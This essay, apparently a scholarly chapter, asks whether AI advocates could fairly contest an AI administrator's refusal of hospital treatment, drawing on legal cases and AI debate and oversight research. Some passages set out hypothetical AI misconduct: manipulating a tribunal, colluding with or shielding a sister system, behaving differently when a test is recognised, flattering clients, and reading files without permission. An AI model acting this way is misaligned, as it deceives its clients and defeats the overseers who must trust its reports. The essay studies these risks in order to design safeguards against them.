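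In *McCoy v. Louisiana* (2018), the U.S. Supreme Court ordered a new trial because McCoy's lawyer, Larry English, had told the jury that McCoy was guilty, over McCoy's objection. McCoy did not have to show that the admission had hurt him. English may have been right about tactics, but McCoy had the right to choose the aim of his defence. The Court said the client also decides whether to plead guilty, testify or forgo an appeal, among other things.

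McCoy's right belongs to criminal defendants under the US Constitution, so the resident would not have it. The reasoning still applies to her because her health is at stake. The advocate should tell her privately that it thinks the refusal was correct. If she still wants to contest it, the advocate should make the best honest case it can, using arguments it need not believe itself. For example, it might accept that her chance of benefiting is only 0.2 but argue that a threshold of 0.3 is too strict for patients who have no other treatment.

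There is also a practical reason to have the advocate argue cases it finds unconvincing. If it resembles the administrator, the two will tend to agree, including when both are wrong. If the advocate could drop every case it found unconvincing, the panel would not see those shared mistakes. The drawback is that the advocate would sometimes argue skillfully for a wrong result, and might take a place from another patient. Human legal systems accept a similar risk and rely on the other side to answer.

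It is harder to say who is contesting the decision when the resident cannot understand the argument most likely to win. Suppose the advocate has found a flaw in how the administrator combines thirty measurements. It thinks this argument has a 60% chance of success, while a simpler one about the April blood test has a 25% chance. An advocate that considered only her interests would use the obscure argument without asking her.

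People already win cases on tax or procedural points that they couldn't explain, but another lawyer could explain the point to them or warn them that it was nonsense. There may be no human who can do that for the resident. She can still make part of the decision if the advocate tells her what the argument assumes about her, what she would be asking the panel to do and what she risks if it fails, and then lets her choose. Her choice would resemble consent to surgery, which a patient can give without being able to perform or check the operation. That seems enough to make the appeal hers, as long as the panel can follow the argument. If the panel can't follow it either, the appeal is really a dispute between two AI systems, and the resident is a party in name only.

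The advocate might also be able to win by manipulating the panel. It could work out from past decisions that one member gives in more easily late in the afternoon, and that another is more sympathetic when a patient's story resembles her late brother's. It could then time and word its points to exploit these tendencies, using only true statements. The resident might tell it to do whatever works. Its duties to follow her instructions, serve her interests and keep her secrets would give it no reason to hold back, so only its duties to the tribunal would stop it.

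Human advocates accept such limits on lying. The Louisiana courts had thought that English could not maintain McCoy's innocence because lawyers may not help a client commit perjury. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed because English did not doubt that McCoy believed his own story. Under the same reasoning, the resident's advocate could present one of her memories even if it thought she was mistaken, but it could not present the tale about the laboratory.

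Manipulation with true statements needs a different test. One possible test is whether the method would still work if the panel knew about it. Describing how ill the resident is would pass, because the panel members already know that her suffering is meant to matter to them, but saving the weakest argument for when they are most tired would fail. The test is imperfect, because people can be swayed by techniques they recognise, and a superhuman advocate might specialise in those. Any rule has to bind the administrator as well, or the resident would be at a disadvantage because her advocate was honest. And if her advocate won by manipulation, neither she nor the panel would have had much influence on the result.

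An advocate could also use its persuasive skill on its own client. Advice to drop a hopeless appeal can help someone who is ill and has better uses for her time. But the resident would find it very hard to tell good advice from bad, and Hackenburg and colleagues found AI systems more persuasive than elite debaters. Their participants were discussing government policy rather than their own treatment, which may have made them easier to persuade, but a seriously ill person with nobody else to consult might be easier still. If the advocate persuaded her to withdraw, the decision would formally be hers, as the U.S. Supreme Court's list requires, but the advocate would in effect have made it.

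Some precautions would help while still allowing honest advice. The advocate could be required to give the challenger the strongest reason for continuing along with its reasons for stopping. Before forming a view, it could ask her what would make the appeal no longer worth pursuing. She could also have a few days to talk to another person before a withdrawal took effect.

She might also stop replying. The summary of *McCoy v. Louisiana* contrasts McCoy with the defendant in *Florida v. Nixon*, who was mostly unresponsive when his lawyer discussed strategy, and who complained about the lawyer's admission of guilt only after the trial. Nixon's lawyer had not overridden his client's wishes, because Nixon had not expressed any. An AI advocate should be slower to read silence as agreement, especially from someone who is unwell. It should keep the appeal open in the meantime, because she can usually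 withdraw it later but may be unable to revive it after the deadline.

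## Whether a challenger could have good reason to trust an AI advocate

The resident could agree with every duty her advocate owes her and still not know whether it was carrying them out. Some would say this makes the proposal pointless. If engineers know how to make an advocate reliably loyal to one patient, they can presumably make an administrator reliably loyal to all of them, and then nobody needs an advocate. If they can't do either, the advocate may be as untrustworthy as the administrator, and adding it doesn't help.

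### Reliable systems can still be wrong

Contrary to the first half of this dilemma, a wrong decision need not be a kind of disloyalty. Even a benevolent administrator can be mistaken, so the resident would want an advocate for the same reason people appeal against honest officials.

An advocate's work is also easier to check than the administrator's. To judge whether the administrator allocates places well, an observer would have to know which refused patients would have benefited and decide how to weigh one patient's claim against another's. The advocate's job is narrower. If it says the administrator applied the wrong threshold, the panel can compare the threshold applied with the published one. An argument that passes such a check is useful even if nobody trusts the advocate.

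Most of the difficulty in trusting an advocate comes from what it might leave out, because omissions are much harder to check than the arguments it makes. A disloyal advocate could make ten sound arguments and leave out one that would have won the case.

An advocate can be useful without being fully trustworthy, which the second half of the dilemma overlooks. If the advocate secretly held back in one appeal out of five, the resident would still have a good chance of getting its full effort, which is better than arguing alone. But the advocate would not help if it held back in exactly those cases where the administrator is wrong. That could happen if one training process produced both systems, because a single flaw in it could lead the administrator to make a mistake and the advocate to overlook it.

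A bad advocate could leave the resident worse off than having none. If a superhuman advocate found nothing serious, the panel might reasonably conclude that there was nothing to find, and she might stop looking.

Even a fully trustworthy administrator would need a visible check, because the patients it refused could not tell that it was trustworthy. According to the European Court of Human Rights' guide to Article 6, people's confidence in the justice system depends on knowing that they had the chance to comment on every document in the file. But the Court requires a person's misgivings about fairness to be objectively justified, so suspicion alone does not make a hearing unfair.

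A resident who simply felt that AIs would side with each other would probably fail that test. She would have a stronger complaint if the hospital could read her advocate's notes, if the administrator's supplier had also built the advocate, or if the advocate had missed known mistakes in trials. She would have good reason to trust the advocate if the facts about who controls it, how much it resembles the administrator and how well it has performed were reassuring.

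A challenger may not be able to obtain the facts that would justify doubting an AI advocate. The reason to doubt a human judge is often visible, such as a family tie or an earlier role in the case, but the reason to doubt an AI advocate might lie in training data that nobody outside the company has examined. If courts expected challengers to prove bias of this kind, few could. It would be fairer to make the state publish evidence that its advocates are independent before it relies on them.

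### Advocates whom the government appoints

Britain has almost thirty years of experience with advocates whom the challenger's opponent appoints. In some national security cases, a court can rely on evidence that the affected person does not see. A special advocate, a lawyer with security clearance, sees the secret evidence and argues for that person in the closed part of the hearing. As Mr Justice Chamberlain explained in *Al-Libi v Home Office & others* (2026), special advocates represent the person's interests but are not responsible to that person and take no instructions from them.

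The government's law officers choose the special advocates. In the early 2000s, they were also the chief legal advisers to the ministers who were detaining foreign terrorism suspects, potentially indefinitely. Some detainees did not trust their special advocates, and some refused to take part in their own appeals. After a parliamentary committee reported in 2005, the government agreed to let people nominate an advocate from a list of security-cleared lawyers, and almost everyone now does. In 2006 it set up an office to support the advocates. The office's staff work for the government's legal department, although the office is meant to act independently.

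The UK Supreme Court accepted this arrangement in 2011. Lord Mance, one of the judges, reasoned that if an advocate or a court suspected the separation was incomplete, this would come to light at once.

The case before Chamberlain tested that reasoning. Abu Faraj al-Libi, a US detainee at Guantánamo Bay, is suing the British government over its agencies' alleged complicity in his torture. One of his special advocates, Rachel Toney, had kept her files and notes from a similar case and openly used them to argue for wider disclosure. In January 2026, the support office told her that the government's lawyers wanted the material back. She replied that losing it before the next hearing could put her at an unfair disadvantage. Six days later, according to Solicitors Journal's *Al-Uzaybi v Home Office*, government officials opened her safe in her absence, removed her notes and deleted files from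 her laptop. The journal reports that the High Court condemned the seizure as a serious threat to judicial independence.

Lord Mance was right that a breach would come to light, but only because a person could find her notes missing and complain. An AI advocate's notes, memory and model are all files on a computer. If the hospital ran that computer, a technician could read the resident's secrets, delete a promising line of argument or install a slightly more deferential version of the model. The altered advocate might have no record that anything had changed.

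An independent body could run the advocate on its own computers and log everyone who had access. It could also publish a digital fingerprint of the model, a short code calculated from the model's file. If anyone altered the file, recalculating the code would give a different result. These measures would make tampering much easier to detect, but they would not show that the model was loyal to begin with.

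Chamberlain thought letting the resident choose her advocate was necessary but not sufficient. The choice would mean little if every advocate on the list ran on one company's model, or if she had only the advocates' own advertising to judge them by.

Whoever funds an advocate can weaken it by withholding support, without altering the advocate itself. In April 2024, 25 special advocates, most of those then practising in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, told the Attorney General that they could not in good conscience accept new appointments while the government failed to support the system properly. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice* (2024), pay rates had not changed since 2001, and the government had not answered a review that made 20 recommendations in 2022. The Ministry of Justice later said it was taking forward 16 of them, although the Law Gazette reports that critics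 considered some of these pledges mere declarations of intent.

When most of a profession refuses new work, everyone learns that something is wrong. AI advocates with too little computing power, however, would keep filing appeals unless someone had designed them to object. One simple precaution would be to make each advocate give the client and the panel a list of the lines of inquiry it lacked the resources to pursue.

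### An advocate that cannot speak freely to its client

An advocate outside the government's control can still be of little use if it cannot ask its client questions. In *A. and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights examined appeals by detained foreign terrorism suspects. Once a special advocate had seen the secret evidence, he could not contact the detainee or the detainee's own lawyers without the tribunal's permission. The Court thought he could be an important safeguard by testing the evidence in closed hearings, but only if the detainee knew enough about the allegations to give him effective instructions.

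The result for each detainee depended on how specific the open allegations were. Someone accused of attending a training camp between certain dates can offer an alibi without knowing who reported him. Five faced allegations of roughly that kind, about particular purchases, documents and meetings, and the Court found no breach. It ruled in favour of two others who knew about the money they had allegedly raised but not the secret evidence supposedly linking it to terrorism, and of another two who faced little more than a general claim that they belonged to extremist groups.

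This ruling concerned detention, so the Court applied guarantees close to those of a criminal trial. The resident could not count on the same protection. However, the House of Lords soon considered secret evidence under Article 6, when three people challenged control orders, which restrict terrorism suspects without imprisoning them. The Lords began their analysis with *A. and Others*, according to the Law Gazette's *Closed material*.

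The resident's advocate would face a similar problem if it had to keep other patients' records secret in order to search them. If the hospital let the advocate tell her only that her estimated benefit was low, she would have nothing useful to say in reply. But if the advocate could tell her that the estimate depended mostly on her April blood test, she could explain that she had stopped taking her tablets, and no other patient's privacy would suffer.

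A sensible rule would let the advocate ask her anything that did not identify another patient. Somebody would have to review the questions, since a cleverly worded one could give information away. The reviewer should not be the administrator, because it would then learn what the advocate was planning.

### Two systems with the same blind spots

An advocate can overlook the administrator's mistakes without anyone interfering with it. Suppose each system, working alone, misses 10% of the faults in decisions like the resident's. If they miss faults independently, both will miss a given fault 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1). If their misses are correlated, the chance that both miss it is

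*p*² + *ρ* × *p*(1 − *p*),

where *p* is the share of faults that each system misses and *ρ* is the correlation, which is 0 when they fail independently and 1 when they always fail together. With a correlation of 0.5, the result is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, or 5.5%.

The resident needs the advocate most when the administrator has missed a fault. Out of 1,000 faults, the administrator misses 100. An independent advocate would catch 90 of these, but one whose errors correlate with the administrator's would catch only 45. The two advocates would score equally well on a test of all 1,000 faults.

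A less capable advocate might serve her better. If it missed 30% of faults but failed independently of the administrator, it would catch 70 of the 100. She therefore has a reason to want an advocate from a different developer, though a weaker system might find the fault and then lose the argument about it.

Current AI systems tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair had answered wrongly. Across 71 models and about 14,000 questions, the two models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a second dataset with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company were more likely to agree when wrong. So were more accurate models, even when they had different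 designs and came from different companies.

These percentages are not estimates of *ρ*, because they leave out how often both models were wrong. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) uses a measure that comes closer. It compares how much two models agree with how much they would agree by chance, given how accurate each one is. For example, two models that each get 90% of yes-or-no questions right, and fail independently, will give the same answer to 82% of them. If they actually agree on 91%, they are halfway from chance to perfect agreement and score 0.5, the same correlation as in the sum above.

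Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. This is a problem for a proposal that calls for two extremely capable systems. But the data came from multiple-choice tests of models that are now well behind the best ones. Nobody knows whether the trend would continue up to superintelligence or hold for the open-ended work of examining a patient's file.

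Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring, which is closer to the administrator's job. Each firm used an AI model to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have got no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, the share was around 20%. Some of those applicants were presumably too weak for any sensible employer to interview, so the share is not an error rate. But it suggests that a person rejected by one model may gain little by asking another.

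Similar systems may also be too easily convinced by each other. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark other models' answers without an answer key. The markers gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. The effect was smaller but still present after the researchers controlled for the marked models' accuracy. An advocate that closely resembled the administrator might sincerely find the administrator's reasons for refusing the resident persuasive.

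Using several different models is an obvious remedy, but it matters how an advocate combines them. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, though some of those answers may have been lucky guesses.

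An advocate can act on a fault that only one model finds. If one model out of 15 finds that a blood test belongs to another patient, the advocate can point to the record, even if the other 14 missed the error. The resident's advocate could therefore have several differently built models search for faults and then investigate whatever any of them reported, though it would have to rule out many false alarms before it went to the panel. This approach works best for faults that someone can confirm once a model has reported them. It would help less in a dispute about the estimate itself, where 14 models might contradict the fifteenth and no document could settle the matter.

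### Could the two systems cooperate against her?

The two systems might also fail the resident on purpose. Suppose one company supplies both and loses contracts when panels find fault with its products. Training could have given both systems a tendency to protect the company. The advocate might then argue several minor points very well, leave out the serious one and lose the case, and the panel would think it had watched a fair contest.

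Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, disputed the idea that highly capable AI systems would inevitably collude in this way. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, an article adapted from that report, lists conditions that make collusion easier, including few participants, similar systems, free communication, and repeated dealings in which each system can observe what the others did. Collusion is also easier if it can succeed without every participant joining in. Designers can make it harder by using many different systems with conflicting tasks, limiting what they can tell each other, and giving each system a single question with no memory of earlier ones.

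A hearing with one administrator and one advocate looks rather bad on this list. It has only two participants, which may be copies of the same model and would face each other in one appeal after another. One condition is favourable, because the advocate can end the concealment by mentioning the fault.

The main objection to Drexler's argument is that systems far more capable than their designers could find ways to cooperate that the designers had not thought of. If each system could predict the other, both could hold back without exchanging messages or agreeing to anything, and two copies of one model would be especially good at predicting each other. Giving them opposite tasks might not prevent this, because an advocate trained to win appeals could still have picked up a wider aim that the administrator shares, such as keeping humans willing to rely on AI decisions.

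Drexler claims that people *can* avoid collusion, so one arrangement that fails does not refute him. But the resident needs to know whether the arrangement in her own appeal avoids it. His argument also concerns systems that answer questions, and is strongest when each answer is a separate task. It is weaker for an advocate that works with a client for weeks and remembers what she said.

Some of Drexler's conditions would still be practical. The administrator and the advocate could come from different developers and communicate only through documents that the panel can read. Several other systems could look for arguments the advocate had left out, without being told how many others were doing the same, and any one of them could expose an omission.

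Limiting communication would also make it harder for challengers' advocates to share what they find. An independent office could still publish successful arguments in ordinary language. This would spread discoveries without giving the systems a private channel, although a superhuman system might be able to hide a signal in the published text.

### Telling the client what she wants to hear

A less sinister risk is flattery. Developers often train AI systems partly on how people rate their answers, which can reward agreeable answers as well as correct ones. A frightened patient would probably rate an advocate highly for telling her she had a strong case.

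An advocate that flatters her about her chances could do her serious harm. Suppose the hospital offers her a less effective treatment immediately if she drops the appeal. Say the full treatment is worth 100 to her, the alternative 40, and losing the appeal 0. If she has a 60% chance of winning, continuing is worth 60 and she should refuse the offer. If her chance is 20%, continuing is worth 20 and she should accept. An advocate that told her 60% when it believed 20% would lead her to refuse an offer she should accept, even if it then argued her case as well as anyone could.

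Asking former clients if they were satisfied would not reveal this. In Anthropic's bargaining experiment, people could barely tell strong agents from weak ones, and a client who lost after hearing encouraging predictions might blame the panel rather than the advocate.

A better method is to record every prediction and compare it with what happened. Among clients to whom an advocate gave a 60% chance of winning, about 60% should have won. An independent office could also score each prediction by squaring the difference between the stated chance and the result, counting a win as 1 and a loss as 0. An advocate always gets the lowest expected penalty by stating the true chance. If that chance is 20%, for example, an advocate that says 20% will have an average penalty of 0.16, while one that says 60% will have an average penalty of 0.32.

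Rewarding accurate predictions works well for weather forecasters because they cannot change the weather, but an AI advocate can influence the result it predicts. If its developer rewarded it only for accuracy, it could tell a client that she had a poor chance of winning and then argue her case badly to make the prediction come true. To avoid this, one system could make the predictions and another could argue the case, or the office could score the quality of the advocacy separately.

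Even an accurate prediction would show the resident only how the panel was likely to vote. She would also want to know whether the advocate thought the refusal was wrong. It might believe that she had been treated unjustly and would lose anyway, and an honest advocate would tell her both.

### Decisions with planted faults

In a real appeal, nobody knows for certain which arguments an advocate should have made. Evaluators can get around this by planting faults themselves. They would take decisions they had carefully checked and change one thing in each, such as swapping a blood test, deleting a diagnosis, applying the wrong threshold or distorting the estimate of benefit. They would leave other decisions unchanged to see whether the advocate invented faults. Then they would give the advocate the cases, with people playing the clients, and record what it found, what it told the client and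 what it argued.

The most useful results would come from comparisons. Suppose a model finds 95% of the planted faults when inspecting the files as a neutral auditor, but raises only 70% of them as an advocate against the hospital. It evidently can find most of the faults it didn't raise, so something about the advocate's role is making it perform worse. Or suppose it raises 90% of the mistakes made by hospital clerks but only 50% of equally obvious mistakes in the supplier's software. The resident would then have an objective reason to suspect that it was protecting the supplier. Giving the same cases to the administrator would show how often the two systems miss the same faults, which is the correlation that matters to the resident.

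Evaluators could also check whether an advocate stays within its authority. For example, they might leave the panel's private notes in a folder that the advocate can open but has no permission to read. An advocate that read the notes might win more appeals and please its clients, but the panel could no longer trust it, so a high success rate is not always a good sign.

The number of cases limits what a test can show. If an advocate finds all of 300 planted faults, evaluators can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of similar faults. But human evaluators can plant only the faults they can think of, and the resident most needs a superhuman advocate to find faults that no human would think of. Another AI system could design harder faults, though it might have the same blind spots as the advocate.

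A more serious problem is that the advocate may behave differently when it recognises a test. Invented patients may be too tidy, the people playing them may ask the wrong kind of questions, and a superhuman system might notice other clues that no evaluator thought to remove. Suppose a loyal advocate raises 95% of the planted faults, while a disloyal one raises 95% when it recognises a test and 40% when it doesn't. If the disloyal advocate recognises every test, the two will get the same score however many cases the evaluators use. If it recognises nine tests out of ten, it will raise 89.5% of the faults on average. In a test with 40 faults, that is about 36 instead of 38, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

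Failing such a test would still be informative, because a system trying to look loyal would have no reason to fail. Passing would be much less informative, because it would show only that the advocate can find the faults and will report them under test conditions. The resident has to hope that her own appeal is similar enough to the test.

Evaluators could make tests harder to recognise by altering copies of real files and mixing them with ordinary work. If the advocate could never be sure that a case was real, it would have some reason to behave well in every case. Reviewers using a different system could also take a random sample of real appeals that the advocate had lost and look for arguments it should have made. This review would not depend on disguising tests, because the advocate would have been arguing genuine cases.

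This kind of review could catch an advocate that held back regularly. Suppose it held back in 1,000 appeals, and reviewers re-examined one in 50 lost appeals and noticed the omission half the time. Each appeal would then have a 1% chance of exposing the advocate, and the chance that it was never caught would be about 1 in 23,000.

The resident would benefit less from it, because the reviewers would have only a 1% chance of catching the omission in her own appeal, and they would look only after she had lost. A right to reopen the case would help her if they found a missed argument while the treatment could still work.

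## Whether an even contest helps a less capable tribunal reach the right decision

Even if the resident gets a loyal, well-resourced advocate as capable as the administrator, three people who reason far less well than either system will still decide her case. If they cannot tell a sound superhuman argument from an unsound one, they may have to guess which side is right, despite the fair contest.

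Economists have worked out some conditions under which competition between opponents should reveal the truth, and AI researchers have tested a version of this idea with human and AI judges.

### What a judge can learn from parties who want to win

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) examines when competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. In its analysis, the judge can verify what the parties report, so the parties can hide facts but cannot fake them.

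A sophisticated judge may not need competition. If the panel knows that the administrator repeated the resident's blood test in June, and the administrator does not produce the result, the panel can infer that the result helps the resident. But it can do so only if it knows that the test exists and which outcome the administrator wants. Adding more interested parties does not generally help a judge who lacks that knowledge, since they may all want to hide the same fact.

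Competition can make up for a judge's ignorance if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Any fact that bears on the refusal then helps one side, which has a reason to disclose it, so the panel doesn't have to know what to ask for. This is a good argument for giving the resident an advocate, but it works only if the advocate knows the helpful fact and the panel can verify it. The panel could check pharmacy records to confirm that she was off her tablets in April, but it could not check a claim that the administrator combines thirty measurements in the wrong way. The argument also fails if the two systems collude or tend to miss the same things.

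Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, offered a different reason for using two partisans, based on the incentive to find information. Suppose a panel can treat a patient at once, remove her from the waiting list or leave her on it. It hires one investigator to look for reasons to treat her and reasons to remove her, and each search has an even chance of finding something. The panel cannot see how hard the investigator works, so it pays only if the findings lead it to change the patient's position. An investigator who makes one search gets paid half the time. One who makes both also gets paid half the time, because the findings cancel out when both searches succeed. The investigator therefore has no reason to make the second search. Two advocates, each paid when the panel moves in the direction they argue for, would both have a reason to search.

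*Partisan Advocates* extends this theory to contracts that also reward the information an agent provides, and still finds that partisans cost less to hire than impartial agents.

This argument is weaker for AI systems because they may not dislike work, and so may not need an incentive to do it. An auditor could also log how much computing time a system spent on each search. A neutral AI investigator might therefore search equally hard for evidence on both sides. Developers could still create the same problem by rewarding a system only when its findings changed a decision. Neither theory explains how a panel should weigh two arguments that it cannot follow.

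### How debate works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a way to train AI systems on questions that are too hard for people to judge directly. In its simplest form:

1. Two AI systems see the same question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements.
3. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true and useful information.
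4. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense, so both systems learn to make statements that win.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a judge deciding where to go on holiday. One system proposes Alaska and the other proposes Bali. The judge prefers Bali because it sounds warmer, until the first system points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them has nothing to add that would change the judge's mind, so the judge never has to compare everything about the two places.

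A judge can avoid a great deal of checking by following one disputed line of argument. Suppose one system states how many prime numbers there are below about a million. It must also state how many lie in each half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong, and the opposing system picks that half. The first system then has to divide that half in the same way. After about twenty rounds they disagree only about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check. Irving and colleagues proved a general version of this result. With perfect debaters, a judge who can do only quick calculations could settle any question in PSPACE, a large class that includes problems whose direct solution would take exponentially many steps.

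Whether an even contest helps a less capable tribunal depends on what Irving and colleagues called their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They said that only experiments could show whether it holds in a given setting. In their small experiment, the judge was a program that tried to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. When an honest and a dishonest player took turns choosing the pixels, the honest player won 88.9% of the time if the liar had to name its false digit in advance, and 74.4% of the time if it didn't. This suggests that a tribunal should make both sides commit to their claims early, although recognising digits is very different from judging a prognosis.

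A hearing also differs from this game, in which both debaters may give the same answer, so neither has to lie. In an appeal, the administrator has already refused treatment, and the advocate has to argue against the refusal even if it was correct.

The administrator may also be wrong without lying. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) points out that a debater who sincerely believes a false answer might argue for it just as well as an opponent argues for the true one. The resident faces this situation with a benevolent administrator. Lies may be easy to refute because liars struggle to keep their stories consistent, but that may help her little against an opponent who isn't inventing a story.

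### Arguments too long to check

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tested debate with people as debaters and judges, mostly on physics problems. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. The debater picks a smaller claim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. They argue that this claim supports their answer, then defend the claim the same way. After many repetitions, they have either reached a true claim or collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

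Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a number so large that nobody has been able to factor it. A mathematical test shows that the number has prime factors without revealing what they are. A dishonest debater can choose some value *X* and claim that there are no prime factors below *X* and none above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but an honest opponent would have to factor the number to reliably say which. The dishonest debater can also say that the honest proof must contain a mistake somewhere. Barnes and Christiano do not think this particular trick would defeat a real debate, because the two arguments look so different. In their physics problems, however, they found no reliable way to tell such arguments from honest ones.

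Checking a few steps of a long argument does not help much. If one of 1,000 steps is wrong, checking 20 at random gives a 2% chance of finding the mistake. Otherwise, the argument looks the same as one with no mistakes.

The resident's advocate could easily face this problem. It might have strong evidence that the refusal is wrong, because nearly all patients much like her have done well, yet be unable to say which step in the administrator's reasoning fails. Equal capability would not help if the administrator could not find the mistake either. According to *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), a dishonest debater can use such arguments to force a draw. In an appeal, a draw would normally leave the refusal in place.

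Researchers have tried to change the rules of debate so that hiding a flaw no longer helps a debater win. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents rules under which an honest system can win with a realistic amount of computation, even against a dishonest one with unlimited computation. The human judge checks only a small, fixed number of steps, however long the argument is. But the debaters must be able to write out their reasoning in steps that people could check, given enough time. This is a demanding condition because experts often have good reasons for confidence that they could not spell out for a layperson. An experienced doctor may correctly sense that a patient will respond to treatment without being able to explain why, and most of a superhuman system's knowledge might be similar.

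*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the two systems different jobs. The prover divides its claim into smaller ones, and the estimator gives each of these a probability of being true. The prover must then pick a probability it thinks is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. If neither system can find a flaw, the estimator wins, so the prover gains nothing by hiding a mistake too well for it to be found.

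But some correct arguments lose too. The prover can count on winning only if its conclusion would hold despite small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims. A version of the proof dated July 2026 corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier draft, which defined this kind of stability incorrectly.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) offers simpler rules and a stronger guarantee for the same kind of problem. Suppose a claim counts as true if most published papers on a subject are sound and support it, and one system describes two-thirds of them as doing so. If the claim is false, the system must have misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers. An opponent who picks one of those two-thirds at random therefore has at least a one in four chance of exposing a false description (1/6 divided by 2/3). Twenty such picks would expose at least one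 about 99.7% of the time.

If the system instead says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, a single mistake could reverse the conclusion, and the opponent might have to check all 50. Under the rules Li and colleagues propose, the opponent can win by showing that the argument is this sensitive to error. These rules make honesty the best strategy for both sides on every question, rather than only on average. Li and colleagues also prove that no other rules could do substantially better on these problems without using knowledge of how people form judgments.

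For the resident, much would depend on how close her chance of benefiting was to the threshold. If the threshold is 0.3 and the administrator puts her chance at 0.05, its argument can withstand several small mistakes, but at 0.29 one small mistake could decide the case. In the closer case, a rule against sensitive arguments would make the side with the burden of proof lose, whether that was the administrator defending the refusal or her advocate challenging it. A legislature would have to choose which side bears that burden, because the mathematics does not determine it.

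These proofs also assume that people answer each small question correctly, or at least reliably enough to build on. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) allows for people who carry out a check incorrectly. A tired panel member who misreads one laboratory report could lead the panel to the wrong decision, even after the debate has narrowed the case to the right question.

### Experiments with less informed judges

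*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) has the most encouraging results. Two AI systems read a science-fiction story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge could not see the story, but could see quotations that software had checked against the text. After three rounds totaling at most 900 words, human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time. People who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time. When a single AI "consultant" argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time, human judges were right 78% of the time.

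AI judges scored 76% with debate, 54% with a consultant and 48% without help. Khan and colleagues also ran a tournament in which 20 debaters of unequal skill debated each other before an AI judge. Debaters did better when they were arguing for the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for the more persuasive ones. A more persuasive consultant, arguing alone, made the judge less accurate. If the same were true of appeals, a second advocate would help the panel most when the administrator was very persuasive.

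But these debaters had read a story that the judge had not, which is different from reasoning better than the judge. Quoting the resident's file cannot establish her chance of benefiting in the way that a verified quotation can establish what happened in a story.

Debate has done less well when the judge can see everything the debaters see. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), debate in that setting did not significantly outperform asking a weak AI judge the question directly. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), also with AI judges, found that stronger debaters made the judge only slightly more accurate. This effect appeared on questions about a text, but the difference between debaters was smaller on closed questions, which come with no text.

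The number of replies may matter too. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) notes that earlier debates with only one or two turns had not significantly improved accuracy on questions from the same collection of stories. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports an experiment on training AI systems with an AI judge. Researchers weakened the judge by switching off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than fifty words. The weakened judge did better when it saw a criticism of the proposed answer, and better still when it also saw a reply to the criticism. The reply did not help a stronger judge. This is some reason to let the resident's advocate reply last when a panel is struggling to follow the arguments.

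The newest experiment with human judges is less encouraging than the one with stories. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked 507 people across five conditions about scientific and technological developments that few of them would know well. Roughly half began with a false general belief about the topic, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated, one defending a true statement and the other a false one, with three turns each of at most 100 words. In the main debate condition, the share of people who chose the true statement rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. A single consultant produced no improvement (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

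The rise is statistically significant but hard to interpret. The people who heard a debate started below 50%, the score expected from guessing, so debate could have produced about half of their improvement just by making them doubt their first answers. The people who heard from a consultant started near 50% and could not have improved in this way. These debates are probably closer to the resident's appeal than the debates about stories are, because neither debater could quote from a hidden text.

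Some ways of combining judges' answers did better. When Carro and colleagues pooled people's answers and gave more weight to confident ones, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussion among the judges after the debate did not help (accuracy was 63.0% before they talked and 62.2% after). People put their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 in about a quarter of judgments, and 75% of those judgments were right. The resident's panel might therefore do better if its members voted separately, and stated how sure they were, before they discussed the case.

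When AI models acted as judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, possibly by chance. Replacing the panel with a somewhat weaker AI system would not reliably make debate more useful.

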